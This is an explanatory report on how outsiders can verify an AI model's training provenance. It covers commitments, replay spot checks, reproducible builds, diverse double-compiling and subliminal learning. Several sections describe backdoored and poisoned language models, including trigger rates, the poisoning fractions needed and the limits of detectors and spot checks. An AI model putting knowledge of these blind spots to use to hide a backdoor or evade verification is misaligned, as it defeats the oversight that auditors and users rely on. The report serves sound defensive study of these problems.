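# Verifying how an AI model was trained when no single party sees the whole process

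## What a training run consists of and what a verifier needs to know

Modern AI models consist mainly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit example data. Verifying a training run means establishing that a particular set of weights came from the data, code and hardware that someone says produced it. The trainer (some papers write "prover" or "provider") runs the training and makes claims about it. The verifier checks those claims, and may be a client who paid for the model, an independent auditor or a government. Provenance is the record of which data, code and hardware produced a model.

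Most provenance records today are statements without proof. Publishers usually describe a model in a "model card", a short document that accompanies the file, and nothing stops them from lying in it (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, 2025). Publishing the code and data as well does not prove how the model was trained. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) notes that two runs with identical code and data can produce different weights, in part because of small differences in floating-point arithmetic, and that retraining a large model costs too much to serve as a check.

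Meiklejohn and colleagues compare model training to ordinary software development. Training data correspond roughly to some of the outside libraries a program depends on, the training code to its source code, the training run to the build that turns source code into a working program, and the finished weights to the program users install. Someone can tamper at each of these points, and the people working at one point usually know little about what happens at the others.

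### From data collection to release

The developer of a language model, who is normally also the trainer, gathers text from the public web and licensed collections, removes duplicates and junk, and cuts the rest into tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. The owner of a website seldom learns whether a crawler copied a page, and a publisher who licenses an archive cannot tell how much of it survived the filtering. The developer holds the whole collection, but it is too large to read. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports using 260 billion tokens to train a model with 13 billion weights, a small model by current standards. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) identifies data extraction and preparation as a stage that current pipelines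 cannot fully verify.

Pre-training comes next and starts from random weights. A program takes a batch of data, measures the error in the model's predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. At intervals it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and often of the optimiser's state (the values that the update rule carries from one step to the next).

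The developer chooses the code, the settings and the order of the data, but much of the code comes from outside frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. Researchers and attackers have compromised both. A cloud operator often runs the data centre that houses the chips. The operator can see which machines a customer occupies, for how long, and how much power and network traffic they use. It usually does not know what data the job contains or whether the job matches what the customer told a regulator. The chip maker knows its own design but cannot see what happens to the chips after it sells them. The developer cannot inspect the chips' circuits, and in a rented data centre it cannot watch the operator's staff. The developer's own staff are also a risk. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with a training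 run.

Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant or an agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a typical sequence on a small scale: training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can score. Outside contractors often supply the post-training examples, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors. A contractor sees the writing task but usually not the model. Sometimes a different company downloads the weights from a public hub such as Hugging Face and does the post-training. That company can inspect all the weights but not the training that produced them.

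At release, the developer either publishes the weights or keeps them on a server and sells access. A published file passes through the hub, where somebody else may replace it. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let an attacker upload models under another publisher's name. Customers who only buy access cannot examine the file. Balan and colleagues warn that the provider could serve them a cheaper model than the one they paid for. The provider could also show an auditor one model and deploy another.

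### Four separate claims

A trainer who says "we trained this model on licensed text in our own data centre" is making four claims at once:

1. The run used these data and no others.
2. This code ran.
3. This hardware ran it.
4. These weights resulted.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For the claim about data, a trainer can show fairly easily that a given document belongs to the declared training set. Showing that no other data was used is harder, because the trainer has to account for every step of the run. This second part is what matters to a copyright holder, or to an evaluator who suspects that the developer trained on the test questions.

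The claim about code covers the program, its settings, the order of the batches and the random numbers that fix the starting weights. The claim about hardware matters most to a government that regulates by the amount of computing, because a developer could understate a run by declaring one cluster and training on two. Aguirre and Millet expect developers to have many incentives to under-report how much training went into a model. The hardware claim also matters for security, since a chip with altered circuits may compute something other than what the code specifies. The claim about weights links the run to the weights file, without which a trainer could carry out a faultless run, document it fully and release a different file.

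In 2025, Balan and colleagues found methods for proving isolated stages of this process, but no working system that let a user trace a model's output back through the weights and training algorithm to a specific dataset.

All four claims can also be true of a bad model. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change how the model behaves. If the data was poisoned before training began, a perfect record proves only that the trainer faithfully trained on that data. The prototype that Aguirre and Millet describe uses a security chip on the server to bind the inputs of a fine-tuning run to the resulting weights, but it does not try to detect poisoned data.

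### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Examining a finished model without its training history works well for checking many properties, such as average accuracy, but badly for finding a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in the user's request. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such models behave normally under almost all conditions, so a tester who does not know the trigger will very probably never see the behaviour.

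Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, put the problem on a mathematical footing. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure accuracy on applications it has held back, but random checks of this kind miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs, and the company may have arranged for rare inputs that it alone can produce. The paper contains two main results:

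- For any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored version that testing cannot expose. Someone who can query both versions but lacks the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ.
- For some simpler learning methods, the verifier may hold the complete weights and the training data, and still no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The trainer here runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

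Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The second covers a technique called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than a large language model. It therefore rules out a test that works on every model, but doesn't show that anyone can build such a backdoor into a commercial chatbot. The second proof also affects the claim about code, because a verifier must know where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them jointly, assuming at least one is honest.

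A more recent result limits the threat when the attacker's secret rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with full access to the model can then reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender has to obtain those examples first, though, and the proof does not address how to detect whether a model has a backdoor at all.

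The experiments on language models are less reassuring, mainly because a small amount of poisoned data is enough. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a second backdoor that the team tested, so some of these effects may fade before release.

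Hu and colleagues tested a harmful behaviour and did put their models through clean post-training afterwards. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection. The largest agent, at 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. On clean prompts the rate was 0.0%. After pre-training, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, so a capability test would have raised no suspicion. The attack still succeeded some of the time when only 0.0005% of the collection was poisoned, which is about 500,000 tokens, close to the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents of the earlier study.

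Poison can also enter later, during post-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November study of coding agents by Microsoft security researchers, reports that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), separate Microsoft research from the same week planted backdoors in three openly available models without retraining them on poisoned data, by editing fewer than ten neurons in each. One edited model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the trigger-free sessions checked. In the other two, success ranged from 51% to 99.5%. One of these two scored 42.05% on a test of agent tasks, down from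 46.59%, a drop that a buyer with no clean copy for comparison could easily miss. The attacker must be able to change the checkpoint before deployment, as an insider, someone with a stolen account or the publisher of a modified copy could. Microsoft has not seen real attackers use the technique.

Detectors catch some backdoors. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes a scanner that found 36 of 41 backdoored models on one task and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can identify the anomalous weight edits. Such scans are worth running, but this one missed five models, and researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. A clean scan gives even weaker assurance against an attacker who has studied the scanner. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy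 team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that poisoned examples can leave no obvious traces in the final model. A verifier therefore also needs evidence about the training process.

### Hashes, commitments and replay

Most methods for gathering that evidence start with a hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file gives an entirely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. So two parties can confirm that they hold the same terabyte of data by comparing a few dozen characters.

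A commitment uses the same idea to fix data without revealing them. The trainer publishes a short value now and can "open" it later by disclosing the data behind it. Balan and colleagues give the two properties it must have. It must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that the trainer cannot open it to anything else. (A bare hash is binding but not fully hiding, since anyone who guesses the file can confirm the guess; practical schemes mix in a secret random value.)

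A Merkle tree lets a verifier check a single document in a training set that may contain billions. The trainer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. It publishes only the root. To show later that a document belongs to the set, the trainer discloses the document and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier uses these to recompute the root. For a billion documents, this takes about 30 neighbouring hashes. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose data structures of this kind so that trainers can prove that an item is, or is not, in the set they committed to.

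A commitment fixes the trainer's account of the run before the verifier starts asking questions. The account may still be false, because a trainer can commit to one dataset and train on another. The verifier can check it by replay, which means loading a committed checkpoint, running the declared code on the declared batches, and seeing whether the result matches the next committed checkpoint. Souly and colleagues also restarted training from a checkpoint, though for a different purpose, when they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its midpoint at 71,000 batches. They could do so because Pythia's developers had published the complete code, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states, which few commercial developers do.

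### Completeness, soundness and the arithmetic of spot checks

Any such check should be complete, meaning that honest runs pass, and sound, meaning that dishonest runs fail. In the strict cryptographic form of these standards, an honest trainer can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and no trainer can convince the verifier of a false one. Practical checks on training usually have some probability of each kind of error, and reducing one can increase the other. For example, if the verifier tolerates small numerical differences so that honest runs on different chips pass, a dishonest trainer can make changes small enough to fall within the tolerance.

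Cost limits soundness too. Replaying every step takes about as much computing as the original run, so a verifier will normally replay a random sample. Suppose the verifier checks each step with probability p, and k of the steps are false, meaning that they do not follow from the declared data and code. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p. All k escape with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of catching at least one is

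1 − (1 − p)^k.

The middle column below uses the formula to give the chance of catching the trainer when a verifier replays 1% of the steps. The last column gives the share of steps a verifier would have to replay for a 95% chance.

| False steps (k) | Chance of detection when p = 1% | Share to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.6% |

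The formula assumes that the trainer cannot predict which steps the verifier will pick, and that replaying a false step always reveals it. Under those conditions, spot checks take little compute and are very likely to catch large frauds. For example, a trainer who falsifies 500 of 100,000 steps (0.5%) will almost certainly fail a check of 1% of the steps.

Small frauds are harder to catch, and the poisoning experiments suggest that one can be enough. In a single pass through the data, 250 undeclared documents appear in at most 250 steps. A random 1% check would catch a trainer who added them 92% of the time if every document fell in a different batch, and less often if they shared batches. If the documents were in the declared dataset from the start, no step is false, so k is zero and every replay passes. Replay also misses an edit to the weights after the last step, but the verifier can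 detect it because the hash of the released file will not match the committed hash of the final checkpoint. If the trainer makes the edit before committing, the hashes match and only one step is false, which a random 1% check has a 1% chance of finding.

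## Reproducible builds: checking software by building it again

A verifier who repeats a whole process and compares the final files does not have to pick the right steps to check. Distributors of free software have worked on this approach for more than ten years. They call a build reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file.

### Source code and the installed program

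In a build, a compiler and related tools translate human-readable source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Anyone may read the source of free software, but almost everyone installs a binary that somebody else built. An attacker can therefore tamper with the build or the download without changing the source (Lamb and Zacchiroli, *Reproducible Builds*, 2021), and reviewers who read the source would find nothing wrong.

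Attackers tampered with the build process at SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software much of the US government used to manage its networks. The intrusion became public in December 2020. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, malware on the company's build server replaced one source file while Orion was compiling. The malware then restored the original, Cybersecurity Dive reports, so developers who looked at their code saw the clean version. SolarWinds signed the compiled software and sent it out as a normal update (Krebs on Security, 2021). As many as 18,000 customers received the tampered updates, by the company's count in SecurityWeek, though the attackers pursued only a few hundred of them.

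The signature was genuine, but it only proved that the file came from SolarWinds. The company had assumed that its build server was compiling the code its developers wrote. If Orion's builds had been reproducible, a second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file and exposed the change. Only SolarWinds could have run that check, because outsiders did not have the source.

### How Debian rebuilds its packages

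Debian is a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of packages, each containing a program or part of one. The Reproducible Builds project, a non-profit, set out in 2014 to make all of them reproducible.

Everyone who builds a package has to start with the same versions of its source code, the compiler and every library the build uses, because a change in any of these can legitimately change the output.

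Debian's build server writes a small .buildinfo text file that lists the source version, the version of each tool and library, and the hashes of the finished packages. Another party can use this list to set up a matching environment. By 2021 Debian held more than 20 million of these files.

Two builds from identical inputs often differ. Timestamps are by far the most common cause, because many tools write the current date into the files they produce. The project introduced a standard setting that gives every tool the same date, usually the date of the last change to the source. An operating system may also list the files in a folder in any order, so a build can produce a different binary on another machine unless it sorts the list before processing the files. Lamb and Zacchiroli also describe builds that copy the name of the folder or the user into the output, include leftover contents of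 memory, or depend on which of several parallel tasks finishes first.

To find such problems, Debian's test system builds each package twice in environments that differ as much as possible. In the second build, the clock runs 18 months ahead, the files appear in reverse order, and the language, the machine's name and more than two dozen other settings change. A tool called diffoscope then unpacks any files that differ and shows where they differ. This sometimes reveals security bugs unrelated to tampering. The build of one genome viewer, for example, generated a login secret, so every user of the package had the same one.

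The last two steps are to rebuild the packages independently and to compare hashes. A service called reproduce.debian.net takes the packages that Debian distributes and tries to recreate each one from its .buildinfo file. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, counts five or six such rebuilders for Debian and asks others to run more, so that users don't have to trust him alone. Users can accept the hash that a few named parties publish. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that they could instead accept the hash that more than half of a larger community reports, in which case an attacker would have to take over at least half of the builders.

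In June 2026 Reproducible Builds (2026) presented a demonstration of software that enforces this on a user's own computer. Before Debian installs a package, the software requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders, and it refuses the package if any of the package's dependencies fails the test. The same monthly report summarises a paper by Bastin and Galowicz, who argue that matching hashes from independent builders protect better against tampering than a provenance record alone. It also reports Muto and Suzaki's warning that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing, for example if all the rebuilders use the same corrupted compiler.

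### How much software reproduces

Debian's figures come from two tests. The stress test varies the build environment, while reproduce.debian.net keeps it as close to the original as possible. Some developers call the second test easy, but Gevers, of Debian's release team, replies that it checks what users care about, which is whether the binaries they run can be reproduced. In the table, trixie is Debian's current stable release and forky is the next one. The figures from 2025 and 2026 are for ordinary PC processors.

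| Test | Packages | Date | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Development branch | 2021 | over 95% |
| Stress test | forky | 2025 | 96.3% |
| Stress test | forky | 2026 | 95.4% |
| Rebuild of distributed packages | forky | May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Rebuild of distributed packages | trixie | May 2026 | 95.6% |
| Rebuild of distributed packages | trixie security updates | May 2026 | 82.7% |

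The 2021 figure is from Lamb and Zacchiroli, the later stress tests are from the Reproducible Builds statistics pages, and the rebuild figures are from Levsen. The security updates are a small group, with only 15 failing source packages. In forky, 36,485 packages passed the stress test in 2026, 200 more than the year before, but the number that built but did not reproduce rose from 761 to 1,256.

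In 2021, Lamb and Zacchiroli saw no insurmountable obstacle to making 100% of packages reproducible, but the share has barely moved since. New packages keep introducing the same faults, and updates break packages that used to reproduce. Levsen calls full reproducibility a political decision, not a technical one. Debian has now mostly made that decision. In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's release software now blocks new packages that don't reproduce and existing ones that stop reproducing, although maintainers can ask for exceptions.

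Reproducibility varies widely outside Debian. The Nix package collection reached 93% reproducibility in 2024, according to Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann. Rates are much lower for Python, the language of most AI training software. The July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study by Dietrich and colleagues, who examined 12,180 popular Python releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source, 60.2% and 78.9% matched when the comparison ignored harmless packaging differences. Cannon (2026) notes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python's central package index still has no defined way to do reproducible builds.

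Reproducibility rates are lower still for Docker images, which bundle a program with its whole software environment. In a study that appears in the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026), Solarin sampled 2,000 public code repositories with instructions for building such an image. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible without configuration changes.

Reproducibility also declines over time. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had reproduced exactly when the F-Droid app store published them. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical, so about 78% of the original set still reproduced exactly. Most failures happened because something the build needed was no longer available.

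### The xz Utils backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins on a computer had become about half a second slower. Freund traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. The backdoor had already reached some versions of Debian and Fedora. In a report in the Openwall mailing-list archive (2024), Freund explains that one part of the backdoor existed only in the release tarballs, the archives of source code that a project publishes with each new version. Distributions such as Debian normally build from these tarballs. That part was missing from the project's public repository, where its developers record each change to the code. In *xz backdoor*, the project's original maintainer, Larhzu, states that a co-maintainer using the name Jia Tan had made and signed the tarballs.

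The source was therefore malicious before the build. An honest rebuilder who started from the same tarball would have produced the same backdoored program, with a matching hash. A reproducible build shows that a program came from a particular source, but it relies on the assumption that the source is free of malicious code, which was false here.

Reproducible builds did help with the clean-up. One analyst compared two xz packages from Arch Linux, another distribution, and found that the supposedly infected one had the same machine code as the supposedly repaired one. The analyst tentatively concluded that neither contained the backdoor, and thanked the Reproducible Builds project for making the comparison so easy (Openwall, 2024).

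A careful packager would probably have missed the malicious change. In Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a Debian developer who later audited the package concluded that nobody could have found it with reasonable effort. Tarballs often differ from the repository for good reasons. The tarball for a later, clean version of xz, for example, adds an automatically generated configuration script of more than 26,000 lines, which few people would read.

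*Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) considers two remedies. Distributions could stop building from tarballs that differ from the repository, or someone could rebuild each tarball from the repository and check that it matches. Arch Linux took the first course for some packages after the incident, according to kpcyrd (2024), a developer of rebuilding tools. Josefsson tried the second and recreated the tarballs of five projects whose releases he had prepared himself. He also tried to recreate the tarball for the current version of xz, but gave up because he could not work out which tools its maintainer had used. His later post, *Debian Taco*, reports that the list has grown to seven projects and that the check runs every week.

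In March 2026, Lucas Nussbaum launched Debaudit, a service that gives Debian a broader check. Debian says it compares source packages with the original project's files or with the packages' repositories. This would make it harder to hide code in a tarball, but a malicious maintainer could still put the code in the repository, where only a human reviewer might notice it. The Debian developer who audited xz wants more code review for this reason, and also more consistent use of version control. About 93% of Debian's source packages have a repository on Debian's own server, but Debian's rules do not require one.

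### Retraining a model as a second build

A training run can be seen as a build that turns data and code into weights, with the training software as the compiler. Poisoned data would correspond to the xz tarball, since an honest second run would reproduce the backdoor. An operator who secretly altered a run would be like the SolarWinds attackers, and a clean second run would produce different weights. Full retraining could in principle detect even the small frauds that spot checks tend to miss. If runs were exactly repeatable, a few hundred undeclared documents would almost certainly change the hash of the final weights.

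Part of the method applies to AI training unchanged. PyTorch and the other programs that run the training are ordinary software, so a verifier can rebuild them and compare hashes. This supports the trainer's claim about code, although the Python and Docker figures suggest that much of this software would need work before it could be rebuilt identically.

Rebuilding the model itself is harder, most obviously because of the computing required. A volunteer project can rebuild tens of thousands of software packages, and retraining a small model is also manageable. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports that training on 500 million tokens took 10 to 11 hours per model on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. Preparing the text took up to six more hours. The 13-billion-weight model that Souly and colleagues trained used 520 times as many tokens,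 and each token requires more computing in a larger model. Having several independent parties rebuild the model and check that their results agree, as in Debian, would multiply the computing again. Full retraining is therefore realistic mainly for small models and short fine-tuning runs.

Secret inputs are another obstacle. Lamb and Zacchiroli limit their method to software whose source is widely available, and few AI companies publish their training data. Software developers can keep a secret signing key out of the build by storing the signature in a separate file, but nobody can leave the data out of a training run. A company could show its data to one auditor, but outsiders would then have to trust that auditor.

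Open access to the data may not be enough either. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used a collection from the chip maker Nvidia that researchers can apply to see but may not pass on. The researchers repeated their main comparisons on an open dataset so that others could check them. Which documents a run used also depended on the order in which the program read the files and how many processes ran in parallel. A trainer would have to record details like these and keep a copy of the data, because web pages disappear just as software libraries do.

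The last obstacle is that GPU arithmetic makes otherwise identical runs produce slightly different numbers. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) fixed the random numbers for every run, yet repeated runs with the same settings still differed by up to about 0.02 nats, a unit of prediction error. Two builds of a program can also differ, but a programmer can see when only a date has changed and dismiss the difference as harmless. Nobody can read two sets of weights this way, so a verifier who can't get an exact match has to rely on a numerical tolerance.

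Training can be repeated exactly, at least on a small scale. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a language model twice on different machines, more than a month apart, and was surprised that the two weight files were identical. Folder names suggest that both machines had eight A100 GPUs. *OpGuard* (2026) applies bit-for-bit comparison to production-scale training so that developers can find where two runs first diverge. In both cases, the people comparing the runs controlled both of them.

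There appears to be no public case of an outsider retraining a released language model from start to finish and obtaining identical weights. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes the closest attempt, a series of experiments that retrained an openly documented Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights but did not aim for an exact match. The model was supposed to have been trained on a text collection with the duplicates removed, but the experiments indicated that it had most likely been trained on the standard collection, duplicates included. The quality of the match depended most on a setting that controls how the program splits up each batch, so a verifier without the exact settings could easily mistake a truthfully reported run for a misreported one.

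## Diverse double-compiling: checking a compiler with a second compiler

Independent rebuilders can agree on a hash and still be wrong if they all use the same corrupted compiler. Recompiling the compiler from its published source may not help, because that also requires a compiler, usually an earlier copy of the same one.

### A flaw that survives recompilation

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first made the Unix login program accept a secret password whenever someone compiled that program. The second put both additions back whenever someone compiled a new version of the compiler. An attacker could then delete both additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the corrupted compiler would produce another corrupted compiler.

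Thompson had read of the possibility in a 1974 Air Force report on Multics, an early time-sharing system. In it, Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out that the Multics compiler was written in the language it compiled, so a hidden entry point could maintain itself through recompilation. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first published in 2005) credits them with the first public description of the attack and adds that Thompson tried his version on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

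Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He used a compiler as his example, but said he could have used any program that handles other programs, or the microcode inside a processor. The flaw would be harder to find at lower levels.

### Two compilations and a comparison

The programmer Henry Spencer suggested a countermeasure in a short mailing-list message in 1998. Wheeler worked it out in detail and named it diverse double-compiling.

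Suppose a verifier has the binary of a suspect compiler, A, and the source code, S, from which A was supposedly built. The verifier also has a second compiler, T, written by different people. T may be slow and produce slow programs, but it must be able to compile S.

| Step | Compiler to run | Source to compile | Output | If A is honest | If A is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | A | S | A2 | A2 is identical to A | A2 may still be identical to A |
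| First compilation | T | S | B1 | B1 behaves like A, but its bits differ | B1 lacks A's hidden code |
| Second compilation | B1 | S | B2 | B2 is identical to A | B2 differs from A |

The preliminary check shows whether the verifier can reproduce A, but a corrupted compiler can pass it. The evidence against corruption therefore comes from comparing B2 with A bit for bit.

Two unrelated compilers should lead to the same file because different binaries of one program should produce the same output. Wheeler illustrates this with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. Likewise, B1 and an honest A are different binaries of the same compiler, so they should produce the same file when the verifier uses each to compile S. The suspect A never runs in either of the two compilations, so nothing hidden in it can affect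 B2. The verifier can therefore use B2 as a trusted reference, meaning a copy known to be sound, against which to compare the suspect item.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

- T, the machines that run the test and the comparison tool contain nothing that would corrupt S in the same way as A. T may contain other malicious code, as long as it does not affect this result.
- T gives every language feature that S uses the same meaning as A does.
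- The settings, libraries and other inputs that affect the output are the same as when A was built.
- The compiler that S describes is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

If one of the last three fails, the result is usually a false alarm, and the verifier has to find out which one failed. If the first fails, a corrupted compiler can pass the test. A verifier can make the first more credible by choosing a T that comes from an unconnected organisation or is much older than A, and by running the test on a different type of processor. Repeating the test with several second compilers also helps, since an attacker would have to corrupt all of them.

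Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), extends the method to the common case in which an earlier compiler with different source code produced A. The verifier compiles the earlier compiler's source with T, then uses the result to compile S. Wheeler also uses an automated theorem prover to prove formally that if B2 matches A and the assumptions hold, A corresponds exactly to its source (soundness), and that an honest A will always match B2 under the stated conditions (completeness).

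One objection is that two compilers might share a fault, because an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that the experiment concerned accidental errors over a million test inputs, whereas only one input matters in his method, the source code of the compilers involved. Two teams might well make the same mistake in a difficult calculation, but they are very unlikely to write the same self-perpetuating alteration by accident.

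Wheeler argues that using T as a separate check on A is safer than giving up on A and compiling everything with T, because an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers instead of only T.

As with any reproducible build, a match does not rule out malicious code in the source itself.

### What Wheeler's demonstrations covered

The 2005 demonstration used GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, to check the Tiny C Compiler, a small compiler with public source code. The files did not match at first. Wheeler traced the difference to a bug in the handling of certain small numbers and to two bytes that the compiler wrote out without first setting their value. After he patched both, the files were identical. Nobody had tampered with this compiler, so the demonstration showed that an untampered compiler could pass the check but did not test whether the check would catch tampering.

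The dissertation supplied the missing case by testing two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one deliberately corrupted, that the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written for research. Both could reproduce themselves. The output of diverse double-compiling matched the clean compiler but differed from the corrupted one, and the differing lines showed that the corrupted compiler treated a login program specially.

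The largest test used Intel's C compiler to check the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4. Wheeler and a colleague had first tried to reproduce the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built, so Wheeler built a new binary to test instead. Getting a match still took a long search because GCC's build procedure, contrary to the documentation, copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. As a result, each finished compiler contained output from two compilers. Once Wheeler corrected this, the results were bit-for-bit identical.

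This shows that the method works on an industrial compiler, but not that any GCC binary people had installed was clean. Wheeler also treated the assembler, the linker and the operating system as trusted. He picked an old version of GCC partly because Intel's compiler could not easily compile three newer ones.

### Building everything from a tiny seed

Another approach is to stop relying on inherited compiler binaries. Guix, a free software distribution, starts from a program small enough to check by hand and uses it to build a slightly more capable program from source, then another, until it reaches a modern compiler. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a collection of more than 22,000 packages that traces back to a 357-byte program.

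That program, hex0, converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its own source is a list of such pairs with comments, and each pair stands for one byte of the binary. A reader can compare the two directly, which is why the Guix manual accepts the binary as source code. Hex0 builds a series of simple tools that lead to Mes, an interpreter for the Scheme language written in about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs a C compiler written in Scheme to build a modified Tiny C Compiler, which leads to an old version of GCC and then to newer ones.

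The chain had gaps when Guix announced it. A 25-megabyte binary, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed, still controlled the first builds. The developers had not yet dealt with the Linux kernel, and the method worked only on PC processors. Changes in ordinary software also keep making bootstrapping harder. For example, building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and C++ is a more complicated language than C. Other distributions have nevertheless followed Guix. In *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, a discussion from early 2026, a participant reports that the Nix package collection had merged a bootstrap from the same kind of seed.

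Bootstrapping removes the need for a trustworthy second compiler, but somebody has to read the source code of every stage. Diverse double-compiling is easier to apply to a compiler that people already use. Both methods still require the verifier to trust the processor. Applying Wheeler's method to processors would require a way to tell whether two chips are equal, which is much harder than comparing two files.

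### Compilers in AI training

Both methods could in principle check the ordinary software that runs a training job. A verifier also has to trust deep-learning compilers, which turn a model's mathematical operations into instructions for a particular chip. A corrupted one could change what a model computes while the model's code and weights look correct. To test such a compiler, the verifier needs its source code and a second compiler that can compile that code. For closed-source products, Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation could see the source privately, run the test and publish the hashes.

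The method does not extend to the weights. A compiler's source determines exactly what the compiler should output, so two honest builds end with the same file. In training, rounding differences can make two honest runs produce different weights. The second compilation in Wheeler's method removes the differences between A and T, but training has no equivalent step. A verifier who has several providers repeat a run faces the same problem.

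Models also write code and training data for their successors, which brings the problem closer to Thompson's. A reviewer can read the code and build it with a second compiler, but may miss a subtle flaw. Training data may pass on a problem even when no line contains a flaw that a reviewer could find.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student often came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights.

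Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that, in the original experiments, the preference passed between models derived from the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

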